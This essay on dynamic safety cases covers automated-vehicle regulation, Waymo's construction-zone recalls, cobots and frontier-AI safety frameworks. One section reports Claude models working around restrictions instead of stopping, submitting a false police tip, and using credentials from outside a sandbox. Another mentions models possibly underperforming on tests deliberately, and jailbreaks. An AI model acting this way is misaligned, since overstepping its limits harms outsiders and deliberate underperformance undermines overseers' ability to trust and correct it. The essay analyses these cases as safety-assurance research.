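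Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a safety case containing claims, arguments and supporting evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and the manufacturer must test the system virtually, on a track and on real roads. The draft also requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, and vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

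According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service reporting than on pass/fail tests. This is reasonable for a system that meets endless combinations of traffic and weather, because a manufacturer could train it to pass any fixed set of tests. But it means more work for the officials who have to judge the safety case.

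Countries belong to different treaties, so there are two sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN Regulation as No. 185, covering passenger and goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle. In a country that applies it, an approval authority judges the vehicle, and the other countries that apply it generally recognise the decision. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect there only if the government writes it into national law.

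ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That looks too early for the UN Regulation. Its treaty normally gives countries six months to object, so early 2027 seems more likely.

The authority learns of an incident from a report, but someone still has to connect the incident to the safety case. If a vehicle brakes late for a cyclist at dusk, the manufacturer has to find the claims about cyclists and poor light and decide whether they are still true. In the voluntary standard UL 4600, safety performance indicators make this connection.

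A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. A manufacturer must have an approved process for managing updates and must assess whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority may need to extend the approval or grant a new one. As under the FDA's rules, the manufacturer makes the first judgement.

Work continues on how these rules fit driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* summarises the drafting group's plans for 2026 and beyond. The plans include system updates among practical implementation matters, and list the safety case requirements and in-service reporting among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement.

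## How far do companies keep their safety cases current?

A company can publish a safety argument, monitor its system, or revise the argument without doing the other two. It may monitor its vehicles closely and repair faults within weeks but leave its safety case unchanged, or revise the case every month but never show it to anyone. A safety case is dynamic only if the company revises it in response to what monitoring finds. Revision is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see, because companies rarely publish the full document.

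### How Waymo approves a new release

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its method in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). It applies twelve criteria to each release candidate, meaning a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a particular use. Some criteria concern performance, such as how the predicted number of collisions per million miles compares with a human benchmark. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses and resolved serious issues on time. The twelfth, field safety, covers continuous monitoring of vehicles in operation and can lead Waymo to suspend some or all of its service.

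Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the candidate. A committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also limit a release by restricting the weather the vehicles may drive in, capping the fleet's mileage, favouring some cities over others or introducing the release gradually. People weigh the twelve results together without a formula, as Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number.

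Waymo uses this approval process, its "Safety Framework", to decide whether a release may go into service. Its safety case is a separate argument that the framework's criteria are reasonable, that its methods produce credible evidence, and that applying both consistently keeps the risk acceptable from one release to the next. A new release therefore needs a new review but not necessarily a new safety case.

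This is a sensible way to cope with frequent updates, because the argument about the method can stay the same while the evidence about the software changes. But a dangerous fault in an approved release is then evidence against the method as well as the software. If the review should have caught the fault and didn't, correcting the software won't fix the review.

Waymo also changes its methods. It often introduces a new criterion for information only, and may add it to the formal review later. A new set of sensors can prompt an extra review, and Waymo (2023) mentions a new city as another reason to reassess risk. To reduce bias, a team that did not develop the methods writes the safety case. The methods' owners and another internal reviewer then check it.

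Outsiders can read about all this but can't check the result. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The testing company TÜV SÜD has seen more. According to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD's auditors examined how Waymo creates claims, finds evidence and manages the safety case, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. They found that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a process for maintaining its safety case, but much weaker evidence that the argument in it is right. The first of the failures described below came five months after Waymo announced the audit.

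### The construction-zone failures

On 11 April 2026 a driverless Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. This chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

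On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The committee met the following day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information. A week later it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update, because Waymo owns the vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the vehicle when it detected that the vehicle might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

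The fix did not work, and on 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway rides in every market the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

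On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

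### What the monitoring found, and when

The spring events show a monitoring system at work. Named committees met within a day of the two largest groups of failures, and Waymo restricted its service. The autumn record is less reassuring, because the nationwide pause came on the day of the state's ban, six days after the vehicles entered the construction zone. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source than the regulator's documents, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If those figures are right, there had been warnings for more than five weeks.

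This warning could not have come from Waymo's crash statistics. The company says its vehicles have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, which can be true even if the vehicles regularly enter closed lanes. Favarò and colleagues themselves insist on judging single events as well as overall rates.

As with the taxiing aircraft's failover, a useful indicator would count failures per demand, which here means per closure encountered. Even then, seven failures in one day may reveal only one problem, because the vehicles run much the same software and a layout of cones that causes one to fail will probably cause the next to fail too.

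The November incidents rebut the claim that the updated software handles closed lanes safely. They also undercut the evidence from whatever tests persuaded Waymo to return to freeways in June, since those tests did not reveal that the remedy was inadequate. The second problem is more serious for a safety case based mainly on methods, because another software update would address the handling of closed lanes but give no reason to trust the next set of tests.

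Waymo's school bus recall raises the same doubt. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Field monitoring identified the event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, which suggests that a particular update introduced the fault. A year later, The Straits Times reports, the regulator began investigating whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

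### Did the safety case change?

The NHTSA recall report gives the defect, the dates, the committees' decisions and the remedy, and Waymo kept it up to date. In the first version, dated 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update after deployment. The 2 July version explains what the new software does. Neither version mentions the safety case.

Waymo may have revised its safety case. Under its published method, Waymo should use field data in later reviews and add any requirements it finds missing. Regulators' documents record its monitoring and repairs, but no revision of the safety argument is documented, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo reworded a claim, added a counter-argument or changed the tests for construction zones.

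To have California's ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department could also ask what Waymo believed in June, what evidence supported that belief, and what has since changed in the way it tests a remedy. The answers would show whether the company had learned something about its method.

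### A life cycle for the argument

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this kind of revision in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*. They divide the life of an automated vehicle's safety argument into three phases. In "baselining", engineers start from a template that could suit many vehicles. In "evolution", they adapt it to one vehicle and its operating conditions by filling in blanks, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones. Each change produces a new revision, until one is ready to support deployment. "Continuous maintenance" begins when the vehicle enters service.

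Their example is a self-driving truck that travels between logistics centres and must not operate in heavy snow. If it leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a safer state, such as stopping. The template contains claims that the truck correctly measures its surroundings and detects when it has left those conditions. It lacks a claim that this detection triggers the manoeuvre, so the engineers add one.

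Once the truck is in service, a safety performance indicator might track how often it fails to detect snowfall. A breach leads to an investigation of the cause, which can result in one of three kinds of update. The last column below applies these updates to Waymo's failures.

| Update | What changes | For the truck | For construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | An assumption or threshold | The permitted rate of missed snowfall | The permitted rate of missed closures |
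| Structural | The claims or evidence in this argument | New claims to match new sensors or tighter weather limits | A separate claim about lanes closed only by cones |
| Meta-structural | The template behind the argument | The missing claim about triggering the manoeuvre | A standard claim that tests of a remedy can detect the original fault |

Loba and colleagues expect many early breaches to need only recalibration. That is reasonable where the first threshold was a guess, since a threshold based on ten operations can easily be too tight. But loosening a threshold is also the simplest way to make a breach disappear. A company that allows it should record why the old threshold was wrong and who approved the new one. The approver should preferably be someone who does not lose money while the vehicles are idle.

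They also want the argument to always remain valid after deployment. No company can guarantee this, because it learns from a breach only after a claim has become doubtful. If Waymo's safety case claimed that its vehicles would stay out of closed ramps, that claim was false before anyone noticed on 11 April. A more practical aim is to shorten the time between the first failure and a decision about whether to keep driving.

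The life cycle is a proposal with one small worked example. It gives engineers a way to classify revisions but provides no evidence yet about whether a company can keep up with them. The team plans a fuller demonstration and a study of the extra work and new roles that companies would need.

### Robots that work beside people

Collaborative robots, or cobots, may be an easier place to start than robotaxis. They share a workspace with people, and their safety often depends on quantities that sensors can measure. Buysse and colleagues presented dynamic safety case patterns for cobots in a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2026 symposium. The patterns draw on existing cobot standards and cover features such as force limits, speed limits, and guiding the robot by hand.

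For each feature, the team considers whether it is possible to monitor the relevant claim, assess it and update it. Some of these may be possible without the others. A factory could monitor the force of every contact between a robot arm and a worker, and software could assess whether it stayed below the limit. But if the factory fitted a sharper tool, the same force could cause a worse injury while every reading stayed within the limit. Someone would have to notice the new tool and update the claim about how much force is safe.

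Buysse and colleagues also propose connecting the safety case to a digital twin, a computer model of a particular robot and its surroundings. Engineers could use the model to explore situations too rare or dangerous to try with people, but they would need evidence that it behaves like the real robot, including after the robot's tool changes.

The paper gives companies a template for a dynamic safety case, but it does not show that any company has maintained one in service. Dynamic safety cases are still rare in operation.

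### How AI developers argue that a model is safe enough

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the term "safety case" more recently. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* noted that two developers had included the idea in their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more dangerous future models, and Google DeepMind's policy included a "safety case with red team validation", in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards.

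The simplest argument is that a model can't do serious harm because tests show it lacks the necessary abilities. The Institute, a UK government body, considered this argument sufficient in 2024 for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. But the argument goes out of date quickly, because a more capable model may pass a test that the previous one failed. The developer then has to argue, with different evidence, that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model or that the model will not cause harm on its own initiative.

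The companies' policies differ in what prompts a new assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) uses one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the safeguards against them. It requires an assessment for new frontier models before release, and for existing ones if a significant change in how people can use them makes the old reports inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a safety case review before external launch if a model has reached a specified level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) adds a schedule, requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months.

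These triggers catch different changes. A review before launch covers a new model but may miss later developments, such as users discovering a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A regular report can pick these up, although it may arrive months late. A company needs both, along with a rule for incidents that can't wait for the next report.

Frequent releases make this difficult. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. At that rate, a company would release about seven models between three-monthly reports, or about fifteen between six-monthly ones. The company could cover a minor release by arguing that the new model is no more dangerous than the last, but such comparisons have the weaknesses already described, including that small permitted increases in danger add up.

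A company can write a new report for every model by repeating the same tests and replacing the numbers, so frequent publication would not show that its whole safety case is current. Repeating the tests updates the evidence, but the argument is revised only if somebody also checks whether the tests still measure the right things and whether experience with earlier models has weakened any of the claims.

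### An evolving safety case for AI

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe how the AI Security Institute thinks a developer could use a safety case from day to day. A writer would send it to a red team, which could reject it and explain why. If the red team approved it, it would go to a decision-maker, who could also reject it and explain why. The developer could keep working on the safety case while building the model, so that engineers could consult the latest version when deciding, for example, whether to train the model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank.

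They also consider what happens after release, such as when someone posts a jailbreak on social media. The response team could open the safety case from the model's launch, check whether it already allowed for such an attack, and decide whether the safeguards are still good enough. This would save the team from reconstructing the original reasoning during an emergency.

The example leaves out the next step, revising the safety case. If the safety case assumed that an expert would need several weeks to find this kind of jailbreak, and a teenager found one in an afternoon, the team should correct that assumption even if it blocks the attack the same day. Otherwise the next response team will rely on the same wrong assumption.

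Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to construct robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are not yet possible. Open questions include how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence, and whether a future model might deliberately perform badly in a test. An evolving safety case can record these assurance deficits, but updating it more often will not remove them.

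### An incident that changed a safeguard

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

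Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this removes the opportunity for harm without correcting the behaviour. It is probably the right first response, since it works even if nobody yet understands the cause. However, the evaluations may become less informative, because a model may behave differently when it can't reach the real internet. The suspension also doesn't cover other internal use, where some of the incidents happened.

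The incidents bear on at least two claims that a written risk argument would need, namely that testing a model does not expose outsiders to harm and that the company would notice harmful behaviour promptly. The two-month delay is hard to reconcile with the second claim. If the company also revised its written argument, it should have identified these claims, stated how much confidence in them had fallen, and explained what now supports them.

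A new assessment followed in November, when Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that month that the evidence included tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The tests are relevant because they measure how often a model crosses a boundary it should respect. But a low rate in a new model does not correct the old argument or show that Anthropic would now detect a false police tip sooner. Although Anthropic clearly changed the safeguard, it is unclear whether the incidents led it to revise a claim.

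### Do AI developers neglect the rest of a system's life?

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the prestige of safety cases but too little of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas much of the work on frontier AI concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release.

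Feakins and colleagues mainly object that a safety argument about a finished AI model often amounts to saying that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe largely because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes confirm part of that work. Feakins and colleagues want the argument for an AI model to also cover choices about training data, training methods, safeguards and monitoring. They also object to dividing a model's life into separate safety cases, such as one for initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

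Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards in the example are that the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A named risk owner must then accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further.

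Earlier work by AI researchers partly answers this criticism. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that evolves during development and helps with incidents after release, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the research discusses the whole life of a system. The AI Security Institute also presented its early safety cases as sketches for finding gaps, so it is a little unfair to fault them for omitting a maintenance plan.

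The engine comparison has a deeper problem. Engineers understand fairly well how a blade's thickness affects its strength, but AI developers know much less about how a choice of training data will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing the result. They therefore have less reason to copy established practice in full, but more reason to monitor the system and revise the safety case, because an argument based on tests can be wrong if the tests missed something.

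The criticism is most persuasive about organisations. Feakins and colleagues reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture and procedures matter only for less capable models. The two-month delay over the police tip supports their view, because no test of the model's abilities before release would have measured how quickly Anthropic's staff would notice. But their remedy has limits. Waymo had written procedures, named decision-makers, continuous monitoring and an outside audit, and its vehicles still returned to freeways with a fix that failed.

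## Why might automating the safety case weaken human judgement?

Committees and audits help only if the people involved understand the risk they are accepting, and building the safety case is one way they learn about it. An engineer who has to write down why perception failover will work on a wet runway may notice that every flight test took place on a dry one. If software writes that explanation, the engineer may never have to think about wet runways.

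Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, was among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), he distinguishes three types of struggle. In Type 1, people produce a good safety case because they struggle, since the effort is how they work out what could go wrong. In Type 2, they produce a good one despite the struggle, much of which goes on tasks like chasing documents and fixing references. In the third type, they struggle and the safety case is still bad. Automation ought to remove the inefficient work in Type 2 and leave the effort that builds understanding.

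It is hard to tell in advance which clerical tasks help engineers notice safety problems. One of Bloomfield's own doubts about automation is that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". An engineer tidying up references might find that two documents give different widths for the same runway, and so discover that the braking calculation is wrong. Bloomfield also notes a lack of studies of how people review safety cases together, so a company that automates the clerical work can't be sure what else it is removing.

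Britain's nuclear regulator expects operators to demonstrate that they understand their hazards and how to control them (Safety Assessment Principles, FP4), and they do this through the safety case. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, extends this to other industries, arguing that people who decide whether to use a system should understand its risks well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility for it. On this view, an operator has not met this expectation if its safety case is correct but its staff can't explain it.

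Bloomfield, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, treats understanding as the ability to use what you know about something to explain, predict and act. A duty holder who understands the taxiing aircraft could say roughly what a slower disengagement would do to the brakes. People are poor judges of whether they have this ability. They think they know how something works until somebody asks them to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent, well-organised safety case could strengthen the illusion, because a reader who follows every sentence may feel they understand the system.

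The argument is plausible, but Bloomfield describes his work as preliminary. The main evidence he cites for "epistemic debt", in which people acquire working software faster than they learn how it works, comes from novice programmers. The argument is also incomplete, because writing a safety case teaches the writer, and the duty holder who accepts the risk usually hasn't written it. Automation affects the duty holder mostly indirectly, because there may no longer be an engineer available who can answer a difficult question.

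### Paper safety

Organisations were separating safety cases from an understanding of the risks long before they had AI. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later described its findings to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

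The aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write its safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home, took part, and very few knew it existed. The customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230, and it did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

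Outsourcing a safety case resembles automating it, because the organisation that carried the risk received a finished document without having to work through the hazards itself. The people who repaired the fuel leaks therefore had no reason to discuss them with the people who wrote about the fire risk.

The resemblance is limited because the Nimrod safety case was also wrong. It doesn't show what happens when people receive a correct safety case that they don't understand. Some automation might even have helped. If the hazard log marked those risks as open, a simple program could have blocked the signature until somebody dealt with them. Hawkins also quotes the inquiry's finding that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

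The same complaints had come up on the railways. Haddon-Cave recalls that at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to chase paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander call the wider problem "probative blindness", which occurs when a safety activity reassures people who have no good grounds for reassurance.

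### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. According to Hawkins, she also objects that companies often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer improve anything, and that many treat it as paperwork.

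Leveson prefers rules that prescribe what a company must do. In a 2014 mailing-list thread called *NYTimes*, she argued that a company following a required process doesn't select what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias doesn't arise. That seems too strong, because an engineer can carry out a compulsory hazard analysis while hoping to find nothing, and stop looking early. Peter Ladkin replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he knew companies which presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that he saw no sign of systematic bias in how people assessed it.

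Other safety-case researchers accept more of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Automation could make this bias worse. If an engineer asks a language model to argue that the aircraft will stay on the runway, it will probably produce an argument with supporting evidence within a minute. A person trying to write the same argument for an unsafe aircraft might get stuck, which would be a useful warning. But the engineer could just as easily ask the model to argue that the aircraft will leave the runway, so whether software increases the bias depends largely on what people use it for.

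### Less practice at a harder job

Automation bias adds to the problem at the review stage. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as over-reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. A reviewer could accept a false claim the software wrote or miss a hazard it left out. The omission is probably harder to catch because there is no written claim to check.

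Deferring to software can be a problem even when the software is right. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that such deference interferes with a person's duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. A duty holder who always copies the software's recommendation may have a good record without exercising the judgement they were appointed to exercise.

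The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. She wrote about control rooms in chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. An operator who takes over is probably facing an unusual fault, and so needs more skill than average, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

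Knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does. Bainbridge notes that people recall what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She also reports a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Dynamic safety cases could follow the same pattern. The first engineers to supervise one will have written safety cases themselves, but their successors may have seen only the items that the software could not resolve.

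Bainbridge's plant operators might have minutes or seconds to respond, whereas a safety engineer often has days and can look things up or telephone the manufacturer. Losing quick, practised reactions therefore matters much less for the engineer. Her point about knowledge still applies, because an engineer has to know that something is odd before looking it up.

### How a dynamic safety case could displace judgement

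People using a dynamic safety case could stop exercising judgement in several further ways, and one could lead to another. Few companies run such a safety case, so nobody has observed the whole sequence. Some parts of it appear in published designs or in other kinds of work, and the rest is inference.

Automation could begin to weaken human judgement through its use of thresholds. Software can compare a number with a limit, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Denney and Pai derived their limit of two failed disengagements in ten from the spread of the flight-test results, and nobody in the example decided that two failures in ten were acceptable. Their design therefore shows a threshold being used where a judgement might belong. We can only infer that operators would come to read "within the limit" as "acceptable", but it would be an easy mistake to make once the engineer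 who chose the limit had retired.

The display then stays green for months. According to Bainbridge, vigilance research had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Haddon-Cave reports a related warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that complex coloured diagrams give both their makers and their viewers a warm sense of over-confidence. The effect is well documented in control rooms, and experienced engineers report something like it for safety-case diagrams that don't change, but for live displays it remains an inference.

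Decisions that do reach a person tend to be small, such as whether to accept a revised estimate or a replacement test report. Suppose one proposed update in 200 is wrong. A reviewer who approves every update without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time and may not hear about the mistake for years, while a colleague who reads each one carefully will look slow. Repetition has been documented to dull people's reactions in other settings. Train drivers learn to cancel a warning buzzer without thinking, and the Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not cause alarm. Nobody has yet shown that the same happens when people approve safety-case updates.

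An automatic edit may also remove the record of a doubt. One of Habli's update rules deletes the branch of the argument that rested on a failed assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, keep answered doubts in the safety case, which is better, but they expect the tool to hide them unless a reader chooses to see them. When Bloomfield had a language model translate real safety claims into logic, it shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". The documents are quite clear that tools can do these things, but it is an inference that a duty holder would make a worse decision as a result, and that would depend on which doubt was lost.

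Bainbridge describes a similar effect in control systems, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Software that recalculated its baseline after every bad month could hide a growing risk in a safety case in the same way. Each month would look much like the one before, even if the aircraft had become far more dangerous since approval.

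The last and most speculative step in the sequence is that people have approved every change but nobody has decided whether the total residual risk is still acceptable. Some documented cases come close to this. The customer accepted the Nimrod safety case with 40% of the risks still open or poorly mitigated, and under an FDA change control plan the agency doesn't intend to recheck the changes a manufacturer has made. However, under Waymo's published method, its Safety Board considers all twelve criteria together for each release. A company that uses automatic updates could keep an overall decision like this, as long as it doesn't treat many small approvals as a substitute for it.

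### Is there anything left to save?

Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA's Langley Research Center, doubt that automation would even be cheaper. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they argue that a safety argument is expensive because it is difficult to gather the data and think about them. Software can do the typing, but typing isn't the main cost, and somebody then has to supervise the output.

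Suppose a safety argument takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on thinking and 20 on writing. Software that did all the writing would save at most 20 hours. If checking its output took 15 hours, the saving would be 5, and if checking took 30, the automated argument would take 10 hours longer than the old one. Cutting the 80 hours of thinking would easily make the saving look larger. Graydon and Lehman worry that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip.

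They also object to the common argument that automation must be an improvement because people make mistakes. Supervising a machine is a different task from doing the work, and they say we don't know how well people supervise. The right comparison is between people working alone and people supervising software. They suggest a third option, which is to give people better checklists and patterns of argument. If a language model is useful because it has learned common reasons why safety arguments fail, a printed list of those reasons might provide some of the same benefit.

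When Graydon and Lehman write that you can't automate the thinking away, they could mean two things. The first is that language models can't do the thinking. They compare the models' output to text written without regard for the truth, and expect the models to struggle with unusual cases. This claim is weaker now, because AI systems have become far better at long and difficult reasoning since May 2025. The second is that the person who accepts the risk has to think about it, however good the software's reasoning is. This is the stronger claim wherever the law or good practice makes a named person responsible.

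Their cost argument is also more convincing for writing a new safety case than for updating an old one. Software can do much of the work of tracing what a change affects, although engineers who trace it by hand presumably learn about the system as they do so.

### Where automation would help

An obvious objection is that people already write bad safety cases without automation, as they did for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some military safety cases, and that some consultants may never have seen the type of equipment they were writing about. Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee thought either. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend all their time composing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

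This reply is right about organisations where consultants fill in a template in a back office. Automating that work would not reduce anyone's understanding, and software would probably make fewer copying errors, but the operators would remain as ignorant as before. The concern about lost understanding is strongest for organisations that currently do the job well, with operators and maintainers writing the safety case themselves. These organisations may also be the most able to introduce new tools.

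An out-of-date safety case can also mislead people. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed and ignored the effects of age. An engineer who understood the Nimrod perfectly when it left the factory could have been badly wrong about it thirty years later, so understanding needs current facts. There is a very strong argument for using software to keep track of the facts it can check, such as which version is installed or how often failover has failed, but a weaker one for letting it decide what those facts mean.

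Software may also raise doubts that people have missed. Bloomfield used two language models to look for defeaters, and found that the dialogue helped him understand the system and that the second model gave him a useful second opinion. But he cautions that the models can produce so many possible doubts that the important ones get lost, and that reading them can displace a person's own thinking. He found the exercise "somewhat addictive". In his trial, the models identified the general class of the doubt he considered most important, but not the doubt itself. Models trained on similar text may also miss the same things, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

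Automating safety case updates gives engineers more time to think about hazards only if their managers let them use the saved time that way. A company that halves the work of updating a safety case could instead employ half as many engineers.

Bloomfield has been developing such tools as well as warning about them. He and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that greater automation of safety cases is feasible and that people should embrace it. Their approach, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), separates "theories" from the rest of an argument. A theory is reusable reasoning that explains why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim. Ideally, experts approve it in advance.

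A simple example is calculating how many failure-free trials engineers need to support a limit on the failure rate. The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the trials resemble real operation, and the system hasn't changed. If a safety case uses this reasoning forty times, a reviewer can study it properly once. Software can then fill in the forty sets of numbers and check that no evidence is missing or unused. Bloomfield calls this kind of work "knitting" and says reviewers should understand the theories and whether they apply.

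The reviewer still has to consider all forty uses of the theory, because a sound theory may not apply to a particular use. For example, the flight tests of perception failover might satisfy every numerical condition but have taken place on a dry runway. Judging whether the theory applies is a better use of a reviewer's time than checking forty calculations, and it keeps the part of the difficult work that builds understanding.

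Bloomfield himself lists several things that could go wrong. Suitable theories may not exist for the system, or may be as hard to understand as the safety case they were meant to simplify. Reviewers who receive a finished structure may have fewer of the debates and unexpected insights that come from building one together. The software might also assemble a consistent argument that does not match how people operate the system. He says a tool that speeds up production but leaves reviewers less able to challenge the result might be a net loss, even if the argument is formally correct.

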